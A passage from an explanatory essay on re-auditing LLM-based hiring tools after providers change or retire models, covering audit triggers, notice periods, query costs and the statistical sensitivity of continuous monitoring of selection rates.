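Such a record would have shown Google's redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash in the first response after the change. It would not have explained why Claude's measured bias changed over five weeks, because the returned model name stayed the same. A fingerprint would help explain such a shift only if the provider updated it after every change to filters, defaults and infrastructure. Providers would also need a common definition of what counts as a change. Facchini does not specify the details of such a standard.

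### New audits after a change

Facchini also proposes that a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint should require a new audit. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay by the non-profit research group TAIRC, rejects any universal schedule and argues that the need to retest depends on what people use the result for. A low-stakes demonstration may need only a dated warning that answers can change, while a test that supports an important public decision may have to be repeated after every relevant change to the model, prompt or filters.

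This is a good principle for researchers, but a law based on it alone would let an employer decide that its own hiring tool did not need another test. Hiring has high stakes for applicants, so a fixed list of triggers is safer. Keeping the annual audit as a minimum is also wise, because a provider can change a model without meeting any of the triggers.

Time is the main practical obstacle to repeating an audit when a model changes. If an independent audit takes six weeks, Anthropic's 60 days' notice would leave an employer just enough time to choose a new model, test it and publish the results, but Google's two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon would not. After the redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash, an employer required to repeat its audit would have had to stop using its tool at once or break the law. Requiring employers to repeat audits therefore makes little sense without also requiring providers to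 give notice.

New York's audit method would also have to change. A new model has no record of past selections, so the auditor can't calculate its impact ratios from real applicants on the first day. The city's rules allow test data when there are too few real records, and a stored set of matched applications would work well as test data.

Querying the model is cheap. Take an audit with 2,000 applications and three runs, or 6,000 requests. If each request uses 2,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, including the model's reasoning, the total at the current price of Gemini 4 Carbon ($4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens) is

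12 million × $4/million + 9 million × $20/million = $48 + $180 = $228.

The independent auditor's time would cost far more, especially for the first audit. A repeat audit should be much cheaper because the auditor can reuse the applications and code. It would be even cheaper if the software seller commissioned one audit for all customers with the same prompts and settings. Employers that had changed the prompts would still need their own tests.

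Keeping old models running is expensive for providers because it takes up scarce computing capacity, so a rule that every model must stay available for a year could slow new releases or raise prices. Requiring six months' notice before retiring a model, with limited access for auditors afterwards, would cost less and still give employers time to test a replacement. OpenAI and Mistral already state a six-month notice period, so a law that made it binding would mostly hold them to their own policies.

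### Continuous monitoring

An employer could also monitor its tool continuously instead of waiting for a notice. Facchini recommends this for organisations that use closed models, because providers do not announce every change.

The simplest method is to watch the selection rates of real applicants. It costs little and measures the tool in actual use, but it is too imprecise for most employers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply each month and the tool selects about half of each group. The standard error of the monthly gap is

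√(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 points,

and the standard error of the change from one month to the next is about 7 points. The employer would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about 20 points or more. A smaller change could go unnoticed for many months, and a large one might come from a different mix of applicants.

A fixed set of matched applications is more sensitive because the applicants stay the same. In the earlier invented example, two audits with 1,000 pairs each could reliably detect a change of about 5 points. An employer or seller could run such a set every month and after every notice, and also watch the selection rates for problems that invented applications miss. If either check showed a new gap, the employer or seller could commission a full independent audit.

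Monitoring by the employer cannot replace that independent audit. The employer chooses the test and has a reason to avoid testing thoroughly, since an applicant might later use the results in court. California's regulations give employers some incentive to test, because recent tests can count in their favour.

Facchini adds that much of the research on continuous auditing assumes that the organisation monitoring a system can also change it. An employer using a closed model cannot retrain it or undo the provider's update, but the employer can rewrite its own instructions, switch to another model or give the decisions back to people. Switching would require a new audit, so an employer that wants to react quickly should have a second model tested in advance.
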